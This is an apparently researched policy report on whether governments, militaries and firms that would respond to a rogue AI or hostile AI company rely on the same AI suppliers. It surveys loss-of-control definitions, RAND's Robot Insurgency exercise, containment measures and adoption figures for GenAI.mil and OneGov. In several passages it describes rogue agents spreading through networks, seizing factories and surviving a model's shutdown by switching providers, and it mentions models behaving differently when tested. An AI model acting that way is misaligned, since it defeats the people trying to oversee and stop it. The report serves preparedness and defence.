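# Whether the institutions that would resist an AI threat depend on the same AI suppliers

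## What a response to an AI threat requires and who would carry it out

AI assistants use large language models to answer questions, draft text, search files or analyse data for staff. Since 2025 many governments, armed forces and large companies have adopted them, and a few firms, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, supply the underlying models. These institutions would also have to respond if an AI system or an AI company became dangerous. Could they stop an AI system or its maker without using that maker's tools?

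The threat could come from an AI system acting against human control, or from an AI company (or an insider with access to its systems) using AI to seize power. Research on emergency response has concentrated on the first, called loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in reserving the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition in the literature and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but can be contained fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and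 maximally severe, such as human extinction. Most of what follows concerns the bounded kind, where a response is hard but still possible and many institutions would have to take part.

### Models, providers and the firms in between

A model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a question or a server log, into an output. The company that trains it, called the provider, sets the terms of use, decides when a new version replaces an old one, and can normally withdraw access. The exception is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without further permission.

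Other firms often operate between the provider and the user. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds other companies' models into a working system. Palantir sells data software to armed forces and public agencies, which may have no direct dealings with the company whose model they use. A cloud host owns the data centres where the model runs. The host may be the provider itself, as with Google, or a separate company that rents out access to several providers' models.

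An agent is an assistant that can also take actions through software, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* quotes Thinh Nguyen, a law professor who divides an agent into a model and a "harness", the surrounding program that gives the model its memory and character. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, and it can switch to another provider's model if a connection fails. Nguyen worries that a rogue agent could survive the shutdown of its model this way. The same design would help a government office, though, because an office whose software can use several models loses much less when one provider becomes unavailable.

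### The five functions of a response

Responding to an AI threat requires detecting it, attributing it, deciding what to do, coordinating and acting. A response institution is any public body, armed force or company that would have to do at least one of these jobs.

Detection means noticing that something has gone wrong and that an AI system may be the cause. Security staff at AI companies and cloud operators have the most direct evidence because they hold records of what the models did. National cyber agencies gather reports from victims. Banks, utilities and telecoms operators see attacks on their own networks, and news organisations sometimes learn of an incident before any authority announces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the warning signs by level. At level 2, isolated incidents appear in real use; at level 3, the same pattern recurs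 across different deployments; at level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. Telling level 2 from level 3 requires comparing incidents across many customers, which the provider is often best placed to do.

Attributing an event means establishing who or what caused it, which could be a hostile state, criminals, a careless company, or a system acting without anyone's orders. Intelligence agencies, police forces and private security firms do this work, and they need logs from cloud hosts and providers.

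Heads of government and their cabinets would decide how to respond, as would regulators and courts with emergency powers, and company boards when the dangerous system is their own. They have little law to rely on. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, but the bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). China does list AI security incidents alongside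 earthquakes and epidemics in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

National security councils, emergency-management agencies, foreign ministries and alliances would coordinate the response, while broadcasters and newspapers carried instructions to the public. Coordination can go badly even when AI isn't disrupting communications. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described an exercise in which NATO teams, some joining remotely from their home countries, faced simultaneous cyber, physical and information disruptions. The teams fell short of the coordination a real crisis would require, and ministries often worked "beside each other but not with each other". Chatham House recommends preparing protocols that international bodies could activate without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial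 Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI systems.

Companies would carry out much of the response. Cloud operators can shut down clusters of machines, telecoms operators can cut or divide networks, utilities can cut power, and manufacturers may be able to disable robots and vehicles. Armed forces and police would step in if an owner refused or the response needed force. The difficulty depends on scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping a system in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug, while a global stop might go as far as shutting down the internet.

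The Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the department would then order the company to use it. Such an order works if the company obeys and still controls its own model. If the company is hostile or the system has copied itself elsewhere, officials would need the other firms on the list.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has rehearsed a crisis that requires all five functions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across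 the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The fourth run had only officials.

The game opens with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. The game then jumps forward a week, and the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems around the world, and have begun to take control of factories. The agents have no known motive and do not communicate.

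Players struggled most with attribution, because the right response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so much of the response had to wait until the players knew who was responsible. They found some steps worth taking in either case: hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous machines.

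The players lacked options for responding. In all four runs they questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines, and they wanted to know which ones to switch off first. They had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Their ideas for counterattacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one run noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, leaving the government without a reliable way to reach companies and allies. Many thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible. The script contributed a good deal to that view, because the agents in it had already spread everywhere before the committee knew they existed.

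The players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly and trace it to its owner, and many noted that the people with those skills work mostly in the private sector. Some suggested quickly partnering with AI labs, which might have more advanced capabilities than the government. In every run, at least some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI-enabled cyberdefence.

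The capabilities that participants in RAND's exercise asked for include backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care, and a trusted channel for communications. The list does not cover a crisis in which the lab that the government calls for help also built the rogue agents, or include a way to do the analysis with the usual AI tools switched off. The nearest item is a plan to keep AI research going under cyberattack so that the government could quickly develop and deploy new defensive AI. The exercise is therefore good evidence that experienced people would expect to rely on the labs, but RAND did not test whether they could manage without the labs.

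Players wanted help from the labs in more than one scenario. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's wider series. In another of those scenarios, an American company claims to have reached human-level AI and asks Washington for support. Players again wanted credible technical verification and a framework for engaging the leading labs.

### What the response plans take for granted

Advice to governments on this subject goes back at least to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which treated loss of control as one of three threats the US government should be able to detect and prepare for. Later plans are more detailed, and in several places they rely on AI developers or AI tools.

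Institutions' reliance on AI suppliers starts with detection. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found that current detection methods rely on pre-release tests and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by independent evaluators. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. The report found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that firewalls and malware detection, though essential, may be insufficient to contain a system that has already gained control over significant resources. Its recommendations include a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory incident reporting, protected channels for whistleblowers at AI companies, and regular drills.

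Senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France faced the same problem in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In groups of fifteen to twenty, they played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's own account of its risks, which might be biased. Acting against the developer also meant admitting a governance failure and accepting the political and economic harm of turning against a national asset.

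This is reliance on a supplier for information, and it would exist even if no official had ever used a chatbot. Being a customer can partly remedy it. Shamir and colleagues report that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to demand more information from developers.

For containment, the most developed scheme is Gruetzemacher's. He names five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system needs in order to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power. Containment means cutting the system off from them. He grades the measures in three classes:

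- Class 0 stays within a single facility and needs no wider restriction of infrastructure.
- Class 1 shuts down computing clusters or cloud regions, disrupts networks, or disables robots.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power, and would probably affect billions of people through lost medical, food and water supplies.

Gruetzemacher also separates two ways of triggering these measures, which differ in how much they might depend on AI assistants. He proposes circuit breakers for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. These are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, and they should disconnect the system by default if the mechanism fails. A good circuit breaker needs no AI assistant and hardly any human judgement during a crisis. For a system that actively resists control, he proposes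 escalation, in which officials at progressively higher levels authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Escalation requires people to gather evidence, write it up, argue over it and pass on orders, all tasks that AI office assistants are designed for.

Gruetzemacher's scheme leaves out detection and verification, where outside analysis would matter most, because he thinks a response should still work when both are poor. Yet he wants verification with extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, and he concedes that officials may be unlikely to get it quickly. They would need to learn fast what a model is doing, and the exercise by Smith and colleagues suggests whom they would ask.

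AI tools also appear among the remedies. Gruetzemacher's Class 0 includes "countermeasure AI", and Stix and colleagues want monitoring by both people and AI systems. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the European Union both to invest in AI defences and to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. According to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, most cybersecurity professionals think that only AI can counter the misuse of freely downloadable models. Curi cites no survey for this, so it is evidence of an attitude in the trade more than of a technical fact. If these professionals are right, a response without AI would be a poor one, so it matters whether responders could get their AI from somebody other than the company or system they are trying to stop.

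### Use and dependence

A function depends on an AI assistant if removing the assistant would make the function fail or slow down badly in the time available to respond to a crisis. An institution can therefore use an assistant every day without depending on it.

Whether a function meets that definition depends largely on the time limit. Suppose an analyst at a cyber agency uses an assistant to summarise server logs, and would need an extra hour to read them unaided. That delay matters little if the intrusion unfolds over weeks, but if it spreads in minutes, the agency loses its chance to contain it. The test also applies to each function separately. A ministry might draft its press releases with an assistant and still be able to convene the cabinet by telephone.

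General warnings about disruption are hard to interpret because a disrupted workflow may or may not be one that a response needs. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio plausibly told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the workflows that rely on it "could be disrupted overnight". In the same article, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said that large companies have more money to spread across several models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few.

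A scale of four steps describes how far an assistant has entered a job. The examples are illustrations.

| Step | Example in a response | Likely effect of removing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional help | A duty officer asks what an unfamiliar error message means | Almost none; the officer looks it up or asks a colleague |
| Routine drafting and search | Officials boil down hundreds of incident reports into a cabinet briefing | Slower work, which hurts if hours count or staff are out of practice |
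| Built into a workflow | Security alerts reach analysts only after a model has ranked them | The process stalls until someone reroutes it |
| Acting on its own | An agent cuts infected machines off the network at night | Nobody does the job until people or older software take over |

The first three steps differ mainly in habit and in how the software is put together. The fourth also depends on what Stix and colleagues call affordances, the means a system has of affecting the world, and permissions, the authority its owner gives it to use them. For example, the same model could run one agent that can only read a network's settings and another that is allowed to change them.

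A higher step makes dependence more likely but doesn't prove it. A workflow at the third step can still pass the removal test if it has a tested fallback for doing the job without the usual model or provider. Routine use at the second step can fail the test if the staff who once did the work by hand have left or forgotten how. Gruetzemacher counts an extreme version of this, which he calls "slow capture", as a form of loss of control in its own right. Institutions come to depend on AI over years as human competence and oversight decline, without any AI system having to rebel.

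The removal test also covers only tools that become unavailable. An assistant that keeps running but gives false answers is a separate hazard, and it can do harm at any step where people believe it.

The suspicion about shared suppliers is right only if three conditions hold together. First, the response functions must depend on assistants, as judged by the removal test over the hours or days available. A large number of user accounts does not establish this. Second, the suppliers must overlap, so that losing one provider, host or model affects several institutions at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate systems. If the cyber agency, the army and the telephone company each rely on a different provider, two of them can carry on when the third's provider goes down. Third, the fault or the hostility must reach the supplier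 or model that the institutions share. Criminals who build a rogue agent from a downloaded model gain no control over the assistant that a cabinet office rents from another company, but a rogue system running inside that company, or hostile leadership there, may have that control.

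## AI assistants in civilian government

In August 2025 the US government started offering its agencies the leading AI assistants for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, arranged this through OneGov, a programme that negotiates a single deal with a technology company for all agencies. Access spread quickly, but far fewer figures exist on how much staff use the tools.

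### The deals of 2025

GSA's agreement with OpenAI let each participating agency pay $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. OpenAI added training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Anthropic also charged $1, and its offer included a version of Claude cleared for sensitive unclassified work. GSA opened the Anthropic deal to Congress and the courts, subject to their approval, and Anthropic promised technical help for agencies building Claude into their workflows.

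Google charged $0.47 per agency for a package that, according to GSA, gave staff Gemini, enterprise search, image and video generation, ready-made research agents and the ability to build their own. Microsoft gave agencies with its G5 licence free use of its Copilot assistant for up to 12 months, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*.

These prices were far below the usual ones. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives the standard ChatGPT licence fee as $15 per user per month, so an agency with 10,000 users would normally pay $1.8 million a year before any charge for usage. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports that a competitor, the software company Ask Sage, quickly filed formal protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its chief executive,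 Nicolas Chaillan, claimed that the two agreements broke federal rules on security and pricing and circumvented competition.

### What happened when the offers ran out

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to expire at the end of September 2026. That August, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* found no public plan for what would come next. GSA and the companies then decided what to do product by product.

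OpenAI moved to metered billing, which charges by the token, a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Under the new agreement, GSA secured a 50% discount on tokens from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay no licence fee and have no minimum order. The agreement also covers state, local and tribal governments, which OpenAI estimates brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people.

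Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* originally advertised Anthropic's $1 offer as ending on 10 August 2026, but it lasted until 31 October. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that a 40% discount on tokens, with no minimum, would replace it. Google kept its flat price, and FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* described a second extension of its deal, to 28 February 2027.

GSA also began charging for USAi, its own platform where agencies can experiment with AI models. USAi had been free since its launch in August 2025. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued it was still worth paying for because GSA handles the months of purchasing, testing and security approval that each agency would otherwise repeat. He also said GSA was moving from small pilots towards broader "operational use", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*.

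GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026, gives the later terms in this table.

| Product | 2025 offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| USAi | Free | Platform fee plus the cost of usage |

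The same list includes xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency and the search assistant Perplexity at $0.25, both until March 2027. GSA writes "SI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications, as Mondaq explains.

### How a low price can create lock-in

A nominal flat price followed by usage-based charges can make it hard for a buyer to leave, even when the contract allows it. While the price is flat, offices have little reason to limit their use of the tool. Staff keep projects in it and write instructions that suit it, some build agents on it, and managers design procedures around it. Once the provider charges by usage, each of those procedures costs money. The offices with the largest bills are likely to be the ones with the most to rebuild if they leave, and the provider knows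 this when it negotiates the next price.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in. FedScoop reported that she told a webinar that most people stay with a product because switching is such a hassle. She thinks the deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but that months of habit would still be hard to break. Federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices for much the same reason.

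GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.6 billion in savings, according to ExecutiveGov. GSA probably calculated this against ordinary prices, in which case agencies would pay roughly that much more for the same access without the discounts.

Metered billing makes it cheaper for an agency to keep a fallback. Under the new terms, an agency that stops using ChatGPT stops paying, and it can hold an account with a second provider at little cost until it needs one, rather than paying for every member of staff twice. However, GSA advises agencies to set usage limits because costs can grow quickly, and a limit chosen for an ordinary month could cut staff off during a crisis, when they would use the tool most. Agencies could avoid that by approving an emergency allowance in advance.

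Tillipman's main advice was to secure terms and "build the capacity to walk away" before the promotional prices ended. Agencies that still pay a flat price could get the later price in writing, record which procedures use the assistant, and practise doing some of them with another product or by hand. Contract terms on moving data and prompts to another product would also help. In early 2026, Lawfare described a draft GSA clause on AI purchases.

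An agency can be locked in to a provider without depending on it to function. It may need six months to leave the provider, for example, but still be able to work without it for a week. Only dependence matters to the removal test.

### How many people use the tools

In May 2026 a GSA official counted more than 120 orders under the AI deals, which had made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. By September GSA put the number of federal employees with access, whether or not they used the tools, at roughly 3.5 million. The civilian workforce outside the postal service is a little over two million, so GSA presumably includes military staff or counts some people once for each tool.

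It is easy to misreport access to an AI assistant as use of it. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over a million "users" in federal, state and local government, while OpenAI's own announcement describes more than a million employees who "already have access". Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), was also describing access when he said that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. His statement appears in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

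The clearest figure for actual use comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, said in September 2026 that more than 70% of OPM staff actively used at least one large language model (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). They could choose ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok or Claude. Starr wanted to keep several tools so that staff could switch as models improved and vendors would have to compete for OPM's business. His concerns were quality and price, but having several tools should also help if one provider becomes unavailable.

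OPM also asked staff how likely they were to recommend the tools, and the overall score was 17.9 on a scale from -100 to 100. The director's office scored 95.7 and the human capital office 64.1, so the tools must have been considerably less popular elsewhere in the agency. Although 70 per cent of staff may use an assistant, many of them would apparently not miss it much.

Official figures probably also miss some use. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study from mid-2026 in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency switches off its approved assistant, some staff may therefore continue with private accounts. This would keep the work going but could send official material to a provider the agency is trying to avoid. None of these figures includes hours or requests per person, which would come closer to measuring dependence.

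### What the federal inventory shows

Civilian agencies must report their uses of AI to OMB every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the total for 2025 at 3,611. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security uses, so the total omits much of the AI use that would matter in responding to an AI threat.

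The total is also a poor measure of scale, because a single entry may describe one scientist's experiment or a tool for a whole department. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculated growth of 69% over the 2024 total, while Government Executive, using a lower 2024 total, calculated 105%. Part of the increase came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it had previously left out.

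Office assistants are especially hard to find in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies consolidate entries for off-the-shelf products because listing every instance would be impracticable. Government Executive still found 102 entries that named a version of Copilot and 25 that named Claude, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The administration had since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, including Claude.

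The best reason to doubt that dependence is deep yet is that generative AI was rare in these records until recently. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 such uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. In 2023 the agencies did nearly all of this work without generative AI, and many of the people who did it should still be there. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known status were still pilots or had not begun, so agencies can hardly depend on those yet.

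The tools that do reach full operation rely heavily on outside firms. Contractors took part in 72% of the deployed uses for which Brookings had information. If such a tool failed in a crisis, the people who knew how to reroute the work might be employed by a contractor.

### Where the main uses fall on the scale

Most of the uses agencies describe belong to the second step, routine drafting and search. Staff summarise long documents, compare proposals and sort public comments. An OPM employee is using AI to go through thousands of pages of training material while the agency merges 119 human resources systems into one. Losing the assistant would delay that project but would not make any emergency worse.

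The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may be an exception. According to OpenAI, the agency used the company's tools for literature reviews that had previously taken days or months, and most initial reports took under 30 minutes. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, so it is probably one of the company's best. If the account is accurate, a CDC team that lost the tool while updating routine guidance would pass the removal test, but the same team might fail it in the first two days of an outbreak.

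Coding is different because the finished software can run without the assistant. OPM staff used AI to rewrite the customer management system at the contact centres that serve federal retirees. If every model went offline, that system should keep running, although repairs could take longer if nobody had studied the code.

Some uses have reached the third step, where the assistant is part of the process. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, an AI tool that reviewed more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly wrote all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. According to MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*, AI agents from several companies have identified foreign carriers operating outside their permitted zones for the Department of Transportation and produced photographs for border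 officials. Officials would have to redesign these processes if the tools disappeared, though neither process is part of a response to an AI threat.

Civilian examples of the fourth step, in which software acts on its own, are harder to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a Forescout security product that detects unusual behaviour and has "automated enforcement", a term that suggests it can restrict devices on a network without human approval. It may well use older machine-learning methods rather than a language model, in which case losing access to OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect it.

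Replacing one model with another is also not entirely neutral, because a new vendor's system may detect, downplay or miss different things, as Carvao points out in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy*. An agency that changes models during a crisis could end up with two sets of summaries that it can't safely compare.

### The bodies that matter in a crisis

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would be central to detecting an AI-driven attack on American networks, adopted AI assistants later than many offices with less urgent work. Hansen reported in January 2026, in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*, that the agency blocked ChatGPT by default. Its acting director had received a temporary exception the previous summer and reportedly triggered security warnings by uploading sensitive documents.

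CISA also had to wait for Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic did not release the model publicly but gave selected organisations access. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA was not among them, although other agencies already used the model. CISA obtained full access in June, but without clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By July it was using Mythos to search government code for vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stanciuc (2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). All these accounts of CISA's access rely on unnamed sources.

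CISA managed without Mythos until June, so it can't have depended on it very deeply by July. The reported work, searching old code for bugs, is also preventive and can pause for a week without stopping anyone from responding to an attack. The larger worry is that the workforce that would have to take over if Mythos became unavailable is shrinking. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that because of cuts, former officials doubted CISA's ability to respond to AI-assisted hacking, and that the agency had never replaced its chief AI officer. CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. If it fills the gaps with AI tools instead, it may no longer have people who can do the work by hand.

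State and local defenders are adopting AI with large subsidies. OpenAI's Daybreak service gives approved security teams its models for tasks such as reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes. A more restricted tier offers specialised models for sensitive work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion in credits in September 2026 for defenders of water systems, the electric grid, state and local government, community banks and others, and wanted them to spend the credits within six months. Every verified government body also qualifies for the standard tier at half price under OpenAI's new government deal.

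OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supplies threat intelligence and incident response to thousands of public bodies, including hospitals, schools and police forces. So far the pilot consists of training and assistance for an initial group of defenders, whose size is not public. If the centre came to rely on Daybreak to analyse incidents, a failure at OpenAI could slow its help to all of those bodies.

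OpenAI is aiming its credits at teams that lack a large company's money, tools or specialists. Those teams would struggle most to replace Daybreak, but losing it would mostly return them to where they were in early 2026. They would be worse off only if they had postponed hiring or cancelled other protection because Daybreak seemed to cover the need.

The evidence on emergency management covers plans and products more than live operations. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes a trial of generative AI for writing hazard mitigation plans. Communities use these plans to set out how to reduce future disaster losses, and don't write them during an emergency. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) identified AI products for emergency managers and compared them with 45 areas of work, from preparedness to recovery. But products on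 the market may have few customers, so this kind of survey can't establish what a control room would lose without them.

*Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) reports that Coast Guard members lost permission in June 2025 to use ChatGPT and similar commercial tools for work. They could use two military chatbots or DHSChat, the Department of Homeland Security's own assistant, for rewriting documents, summarising reports and basic coding. The department could evidently move this kind of work to other tools by changing its policy, although it already had alternatives ready. DHSChat only partly frees the department from commercial suppliers. The department developed it internally, but its underlying capabilities are the same as those of tools such as ChatGPT, according to Government Executive (2024).

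The OneGov deals also cover the bodies that would make decisions. Congress and the courts could buy Claude in 2025 if they approved it, and the new OpenAI agreement covers all three branches, but this doesn't show that any congressional committee uses an assistant to draft emergency laws. OMB's Ueland suggested using AI to check that executive orders, OMB memos and other policy documents follow presidential intent. The Department of Health and Human Services already has tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders. In a crisis, such tools could help officials check whether agencies were following instructions, but ministers and senior aides could still give those instructions without them.

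AI testing institutes are a special case because they need access to a model to examine it. Even if their staff wrote every report without AI, a hostile provider could obstruct their work by withholding the model or its records.

The administration has ordered a new portal, America.gov, where people will be able to ask questions in plain language and complete some government transactions. According to Mondaq, the order keeps the existing telephone, postal, in-person and agency channels. If agencies keep those channels properly staffed, the public will have a fallback that doesn't depend on an AI model.

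### Europe and NATO

Outside the United States, the available figures concern cyber defence more than office work, and many come from the supplier. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the bodies with access to the company's cyber models. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is using Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure.

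ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have public fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the EU's own institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws this review found and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's national response team found six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik routers with help from OpenAI's models. Researchers directed that work, tested the findings on real equipment and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks they had already observed.

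The models helped these agencies find flaws faster, and people could still judge the results. Losing the models would leave more flaws undiscovered over the following months, but it would not by itself stop a national team from collecting reports, warning network operators or telling them which machines to disconnect.

OpenAI gives a volume figure only for NATO, whose communications agency uses the models to help protect the alliance's networks. NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month. That is far more text than its staff could read, so software must process most of it. Whether NATO could defend its networks without the models depends on what that software does. If it mostly reviews code, the work can wait, but if analysts need it to sort live alerts, they would have to replace it within hours.

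## AI assistants in armed forces and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon offers AI assistants to nearly all its staff for unclassified office work. Its secret networks also run models from some of the same companies, including inside Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and planning strikes. Losing the office assistants would mostly delay paperwork, but a military operation could slow down if Maven lost its models.

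The Pentagon's AI office signed contracts with four leading AI providers in the summer of 2025. It signed with OpenAI in June for up to $200 million, and with xAI, Google and Anthropic on similar terms weeks later, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. Anthropic lost its place among them in 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its model, Claude.

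### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for these assistants, opened on 9 December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Breaking Defense reported that Grok was on the site by Christmas 2025, but it probably mistook an announcement for a launch. If so, the portal relied entirely on Google for almost nine months.

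Officials have given the following figures for users.

| When | Number | What officials said they were counting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | People already using generative AI |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users of GenAI.mil |
| April 2026 | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| July to September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have used GenAI.mil since its launch |

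The June figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, accepted his claim and reported 1.5 million daily users. The figure was almost certainly the total number of people who had ever logged in. The Pentagon's February and April figures counted unique users. Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that its August figure, 1.7 million "since its launch", did too.

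James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave a better idea of daily use in September, when he said that about half a million of the 1.7 million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). If 1.5 million people had been using it daily in June, two thirds of them would have had to stop doing so over the summer, while the portal was still gaining users. Mazol also explained that the original 80,000 were using older tools, some of them built by the military, and so were not GenAI.mil's first users.

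Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a senior official for the figure in its title. That weekly figure is higher than the 1.7 million users reported for the portal's entire history. Officials had been quoting the 1.7 million since July, so it may have been out of date. Until the Pentagon explains the difference, half a million regular users, or about one in six staff, is the safer figure for judging dependence.

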